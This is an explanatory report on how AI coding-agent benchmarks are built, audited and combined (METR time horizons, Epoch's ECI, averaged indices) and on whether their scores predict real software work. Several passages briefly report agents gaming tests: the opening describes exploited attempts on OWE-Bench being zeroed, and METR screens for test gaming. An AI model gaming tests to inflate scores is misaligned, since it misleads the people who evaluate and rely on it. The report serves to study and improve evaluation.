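Careful design can keep the effect of gaming small. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, grades the work offline in a separate environment, using inputs that the agent never sees. After a review of all 2,912 attempts by 14 models, eight scores were set to zero. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and left the ranking unchanged. The paper adds that finding no exploit doesn't prove there was none.

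### Audit trails and what they cost

Ganhotra proposed in November 2026 that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. For each benchmark, it would state how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are more reliable than the rest, the leaderboard would give a second score for those tasks alone. The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

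OpenAI released its reviewers' notes on every task in 2024, but in 2026 it published the results of both audits without saying which tasks were flawed, as Ganhotra points out. Other researchers therefore can't use its findings to exclude the flawed tasks and recalculate scores. When *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) excluded suspect tasks from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, scores changed enough to affect decisions based on rankings.

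Many benchmark papers omit basic information about their runs. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, harness, model settings, costs and failures. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, while the four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone, so another reader might have given somewhat different scores.

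Skilled labour is the largest cost of an audit trail. Reviewers checked each of 1,699 tasks three times in 2024, for a total of 5,097 reviews, but at least 82 flawed tasks still passed. OpenAI's February audit required at least 828 more reviews, and the engineers' part of its July audit required 1,430. If each review took half an hour, the July reviews alone would have occupied one engineer for about 18 working weeks. Agents can do some of this work more cheaply, but OpenAI's agent-assisted review in July found 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

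Publishing the audit trail can also damage the benchmark. Future models could learn what to write from a list of the unstated details that tests require, much as they could from a leaked solution. Builders could withhold the list until they retire the benchmark, but that would be too late to help anyone choosing between current models. This damage matters less for the two benchmarks that OpenAI audited, since it had already stopped recommending them.

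Rescoring models on only the sound tasks can introduce a new bias. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it reviewed from SWE-benchVerified because o3 often failed them. Removing the flawed ones would remove mostly failures from o3's record, but might remove more successes from the record of a rival that failed different tasks. The new score would favour o3 even if reviewers judged every task correctly. To avoid this, reviewers would have to check every task or a random sample, including the many tasks that leading models already pass.

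## Combining task results into general measures of capability

A benchmark score means little outside that benchmark, even if the tests are flawless. There is no formula for converting a score on ProgramBench into one on MirrorCode, because each benchmark has its own scale. Each also covers only one kind of work, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Tasks hard enough to separate today's leading models are usually impossible for much older ones, so scores on those tasks can't show how much models have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, gives GPT-2 and o1 as an example of two models too far apart to compare meaningfully on one benchmark.

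Researchers combine task results to compare models over several years or across several kinds of work. METR places tasks on a scale of how long they take humans, Artificial Analysis averages the scores from three benchmarks, and Epoch AI fits many benchmarks to a common scale.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

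1. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. Run the agent six times on every task.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

*p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))*, where *σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is 50%. Each doubling of *t* lowers that expression by *β*.

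Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a *β* of 0.6. Halving 8 hours twice gives 2 hours, so for a 2-hour task *p* = σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

METR also reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model's predicted success rate is 80%. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when *x* is about 1.39. Starting from 8 hours, that takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings of task length, so this model's 80% horizon is 8 / 2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours. A model with the same 8-hour horizon but a *β* of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 3.6 hours.

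On the original curve, the 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

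### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR's tasks come from three sets. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, HCAST covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and SWAA contains very short software tasks. In the first version, the tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human time, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

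The people who attempt the tasks have an average of about five years' relevant experience, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, but METR lacked a usable time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Only five of the 31 longest tasks have times measured from people's attempts.

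METR also checks the agents' attempts for test gaming. Software and reviewers flag suspicious attempts, and several people then decide whether to change the score.

### From four minutes to about a working week

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's early 2026 estimates as 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

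The last estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks of known length for the curve to locate the 50% point precisely.

The growth rate is easier to estimate than the latest horizon. METR's 2025 analysis found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, doubling about every three and a half months.

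When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR judged that the model's abilities were roughly on trend, and that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

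METR published new estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

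### Objections and METR's replies

In 2025, the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The task topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even unintentionally. One of the original paper's authors replied in the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable margins of error, because good tasks are expensive to create.

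METR has added tasks since then, but timing people on the longest ones is still expensive. Having four people each attempt a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. The alternative is to guess how long a person would need, as in the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for MirrorCode's gotree task.

Errors in human completion times affect every model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in these times included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 hours or 28 hours.

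METR's method also excludes failed human attempts. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up, the task counts as four hours long, though most people would evidently need longer. Allowing for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%. If every task took twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that varies with task length could still distort the trend. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

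METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires have never seen the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish much faster.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR acknowledges this and reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole. Its study of nine benchmarks in other fields, including mathematics and self-driving, found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed in length. The doubling time measured on software tasks may therefore apply to other fields, but an eight-hour horizon on software tasks does not imply the same horizon elsewhere.

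The November update included tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks relate more to AI research than to programming, but the results show that a model with a long time horizon can fall far short when no test defines success.

Another objection is that the curve assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the data determine the curve's shape. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for models, while difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though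 METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase.

Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the choice of curve matters less for current models. But longer tasks could contain another flat or steep region that the standard curve would miss.

METR had examined alternative curves before this paper appeared, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Correcting a mistake in the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Otherwise, METR found that reasonable alternatives generally gave horizons within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve.

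### Averaging three benchmarks

A plain average is easier to calculate than a time horizon because it needs no human times. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* describes version 2.1 of its Coding Agent Index, which gives equal weight to three benchmarks:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with 132 software engineering tasks
- Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 command-line tasks
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, with 124 technical questions about existing code

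Each agent attempts every task three times. Its score on a benchmark is the average over those attempts, and the index is the average of its scores on the three benchmarks.

The index weights the three benchmarks equally, but this gives their individual tasks unequal weights. One Terminal-Bench task makes up 0.51% of the index, twice as much as one FrontierCode task. Benchmarks whose scores vary more also have more influence on the ranking. If every leading agent scored between 86% and 88% on one benchmark, that benchmark would barely affect their order, even though it made up a third of the index.

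The choice of benchmarks matters too. The scores in this example are invented.

| Benchmark | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requests | 40 | 46 |
| Command-line tasks | 60 | 64 |
| Questions about code | 80 | 64 |
| **Average of these three** | **60** | **58** |
| Programs written from scratch | 30 | 40 |
| **Average with programs instead of questions** | **43.3** | **50** |

Agent B is better at both kinds of programming in the first set, but Agent A has the higher average because it answers questions so well. Replacing the questions with creation tasks puts Agent B ahead by almost seven points. Someone who wants software written should prefer the second average, while someone who mostly needs old code explained might prefer the first.

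The order of the leading agents in the real index also changed when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. The company advises reading the index alongside the separate scores, since agents with similar totals can have different strengths.

### Fitting benchmarks to a common scale

An average can compare two models only if both have taken the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this restriction by using item response theory, a method from education that compares pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in this way, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

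*expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))*

*C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α_b* is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The fitting procedure estimates the values that best match all the known scores.

Suppose that two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have an *α* of 0.1. A model scores 88% on the easy one, so its capability is 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty, because σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. The same model scores 27% on the hard one, so its capability is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder than the easy one.

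Now suppose a second model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a third scores 50% on the hard one. Each model's capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took, so the third model is 30 points ahead of the second. These two models never took the same benchmark, but they can be compared because the first model took both. If only one model had taken both, an error in either of its scores would distort the comparison, so Epoch AI uses every model that has taken more than one benchmark.

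*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium effort) at 150. A 20-point lead does not correspond directly to hours of work or tasks completed, but Epoch AI can convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. When a benchmark's curve of score against capability is steep, a small rise in capability takes models from low scores to high ones, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

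METR's curve has the same mathematical form but uses human time instead of a fitted difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian write that dropping human time lets Epoch AI combine many more benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

The ECI also measures general capability rather than software creation. Its data include mathematics benchmarks such as FrontierMath, so a model's score could rise without the model getting better at programming. The same approach could fit a scale to coding benchmarks alone, and when Epoch AI introduced the index, it said it planned to let users choose which benchmarks to include.

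Converting an ECI value into a time horizon adds uncertainty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated this way with AI companies' internal figures. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The conversion may account for some of that difference, so these ratios don't measure the error in METR's own results.

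### Is coding one ability or several?

Anyone who uses a single number for coding ability assumes that agents better at one kind of programming are usually better at the others. Researchers can test this by calculating the correlation between two sets of scores, which is 1 when the scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Correlations between benchmarks can easily look too strong, because newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything. A comparison that runs from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will show a high correlation between almost any two benchmarks. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores correlate strongly across children aged five to fifteen, even if the best reader in a class is often not the best at arithmetic.

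One exceptional model can have a similar effect. For the six models whose scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0 appear earlier, the correlation between the two versions is 0.85, but it falls to 0.42 without Claude Fable 5. With so few models, neither figure is a reliable estimate.

Models of similar strength often change places from one benchmark to another. The table compares GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, using percentages from mid-2026.

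| Benchmark | Kind of work | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench (at least 95% of tests passed) | Creation | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| MirrorCode | Creation | 44 | 56 |
| FeatureBench Lite | Extension | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| GSO | Faster code | 40.2 | 44.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, both in Terminus 2 | Command-line tasks | 78.2 | 66.1 |

A different model does better on each of the two creation benchmarks, perhaps because their test conditions differ so much. If creation were a distinct ability, the same model should at least do better on both. The comparison is rough, because the harnesses differ on some benchmarks and FeatureBench Lite has only 30 tasks.

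ScratchWorld provides a more controlled comparison because its debug, extend, create and compute tasks all use the same harness. When agents used commands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four task types, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all four. A single ability would produce this pattern, but three models are too few to rule out separate abilities, and GPT-5 did best overall when agents had to drag blocks instead.

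Lower scores on one type of task are not evidence that it requires a separate ability. Models did worse on RoadmapBench's new components than on its bug fixes, but new components may be harder for every model, and the same models may still score highest on both.

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) explains that stronger evidence would require benchmarks meant to measure the same ability to agree with one another (convergent validity) and to be distinguishable from benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, two debugging benchmarks should rank agents more similarly than a debugging benchmark and a creation benchmark do.

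Published scores make this hard to test. Berndt and colleagues examined the nine coding benchmarks in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 appeared in all three reports. Of the eight benchmarks with enough information to analyse, only two explicitly stated what ability they were meant to measure. Most reported little more than a pass rate, and their task categories varied too much to compare easily.

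Berndt and colleagues plan to test how many separate abilities account for coding scores. Such a test would need many agents of similar strength, all attempting many tasks of each type under the same conditions.

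## Whether benchmark scores predict real software work

Even if two benchmarks rank agents identically, both could be poor predictors of how useful those agents are at work. Researchers have compared benchmark scores with maintainers' opinions of agents' code, freelancers' pay, the output of programmers who use AI, and how agents performed on real jobs at an AI company.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

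METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (sets of edits) that five models from 2024 and 2025 had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The main analysis covers only patches that had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents hadn't been told to write any.

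METR also included 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 points below their benchmark scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests.

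The 68% figure rests on 47 patches, so its 95% margin of error is about ±13 points. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. If the true rate for human patches were 55%, the average gap would shrink from 24 points to about 16, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where a passing patch didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

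METR calculated a time horizon for each model twice, once using the tests and once using the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
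| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but ties for last by maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon falls by a factor of about six when maintainers' decisions replace the tests, though these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length. METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were also improving more slowly than test scores.

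The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference could come from a strict reviewer as easily as from the project. Each agent also submitted only once, whereas human contributors normally revise their patches after getting comments, so METR stresses that the agents might still be able to meet the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Later results come from benchmarks such as FrontierCode, which includes maintainers' own criteria in its grading.

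### Pricing tasks at what freelancers earned

A success rate counts a spelling correction and a month's work equally. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead weights each task by its price. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth over $1 million in total, from minor bug fixes to features worth up to $32,000. If job *i* paid *v_i* dollars, and *u_i* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

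*earnings = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + … + u_nv_n*

Suppose three jobs pay $250, $750 and $16,000. An agent that completes only the first two has a success rate of 67% but earns 6% of the money.

In the programming jobs, the model writes the code, and tests check the whole application. Experienced engineers verified these tests three times. In the management jobs, the model chooses among technical proposals, and the grader compares its choice with the original manager's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, for estimated earnings of about $403,000.

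That total doesn't show what the model could have earned as a programmer, because it includes the management jobs, where the model did better. The prices also reflect what clients paid people, who may have had to work out what the client wanted before writing any code.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR (2026) describes two randomised trials with experienced open-source programmers. Participants listed jobs they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, with 16 programmers and 246 jobs. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

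METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks and people that AI helps most, and METR believes its estimate of AI's benefit is too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged participants. Measuring the time spent on each task also became harder,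 because programmers worked on something else while an agent was running.

Asking people for their own estimates avoids the refusals but introduces other errors. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew that the earlier trial had found a gap between perceived and actual gains. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The survey respondents and trial participants were different groups, and value isn't the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the larger estimates.

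### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Records of programmers' work cover far more people than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

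To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 (1.5 times as many) while those coworkers go from 20 to 22 (1.1 times), the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36 times.

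The main estimate was that AI multiplied the company's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The effect could be as high as 2.09 times if better models and other AI tools also caused the rise that all the developers shared. It could also be lower than 1.46, since developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

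Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it can't rule out unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

People also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end.

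Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, and the last two were widely considered large advances in agentic coding. Developers who used AI did not clearly pull further ahead of those who didn't after any of the three releases. This comparison could easily have missed an effect, because few developers still worked without AI (36 after Opus 4.6), and better models may have helped both groups through tools such as AI reviewers.

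### From lines of code to finished products

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may use it privately. The table shows adopters' estimated output with autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

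| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The paper reports that coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, while releases rose 30%. Lines of code are evidently a poor measure of finished work. METR (2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had increased the company's merged lines of code eightfold.

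Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, *A*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one can't easily replace the other. If both have equal weight, chosen here to keep the example simple, the formula is

*output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output to only 1.21, and no increase in *A* can raise it above 1.26 unless human effort (*H*) also increases. So if a team has to review and release code by hand, and puts in no more effort than before, even an agent that writes unlimited code can raise the team's output by at most 26%.

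Even published software may find no users. Demirer and colleagues examined Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications had generally risen since mid-2025, though it changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Many of the extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, and demand for that software may be different.

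### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish jobs for its researchers without human help. The figures below, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), group the jobs by how long they would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
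| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are rough because both lie near or below the shortest jobs in the data, but even the October figure is far below the time horizon of a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on benchmark tasks. One reason may be that OpenAI's researchers know their own code, unlike the people who time METR's tasks.

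The same calculation implies that the horizon doubled in about five months, compared with the reported 3.6 months on benchmark tasks. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which jobs they gave to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers began delegating harder jobs, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit agents.

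Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, so an average across both would be a poor guide to either.

### Why scores and delivered software diverge

Benchmarks grade programs automatically, but at a company someone has to review them. He and colleagues studied one company where pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests, after adjusting for size. Agents can write code faster than people can check it, so unfinished reviews pile up.

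Most benchmarks also supply the requirements in writing, whereas programmers often have to get them from colleagues, as the agents do in SWE-CoWork.

New code has to fit into a company's existing software. In a study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause of the difference.

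An agent gets credit on a benchmark for a working feature whether or not anyone wants it. Some programmers in METR's second trial said that when they had an agent, they chose different kinds of jobs to suit it. Finishing such a job in a tenth of the time adds little value if nobody would otherwise have thought the job worth doing.

Benchmarks and field data agree better on the direction of progress. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The gains also followed major model launches. Studies of older tools found smaller effects. For example, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reported a 3.6% productivity gain by the end of 2024. Part of that difference comes from measuring different things, but OpenAI's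 internal success rates rose over the same months of 2026 as benchmark scores.

### Do benchmarks overstate or understate usefulness?

The maintainer study is the most direct evidence that benchmarks overstate how well agents do real software work, because it included patches that passed the tests but failed human review. The choice of tasks may add to the error, and Epoch AI questions whether SWE-bench Verified scores predict performance on private code.

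Benchmarks could understate agents' usefulness if they allow too little time or money. Many spend $1 to $10 per task, while the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October at list prices, across an unknown number of jobs. Most benchmarks also make the agent work alone. An agent that completes 90% of a program fails the task, even though a programmer might finish the rest in an hour. OpenAI's researchers evidently value this kind of help, since the median respondent to an internal survey would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents, although the question was hypothetical.

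Faulty tests also lower scores. OpenAI attributes these faults to the way issues and pull requests develop through long discussions between people. The size of the effect on SWE-bench Verified is disputed. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue, which suggests a much smaller problem than OpenAI's audit of hard tasks did. However, neither sample was random.

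An agent may fail one task because of a faulty test and pass another with code that no maintainer would accept, so both errors can affect the same score. METR suggests comparing how long people and agents take to produce a finished patch, including time spent on review and revision. This would credit an agent for work that needs only a small correction, but count the reviewer's time against it.
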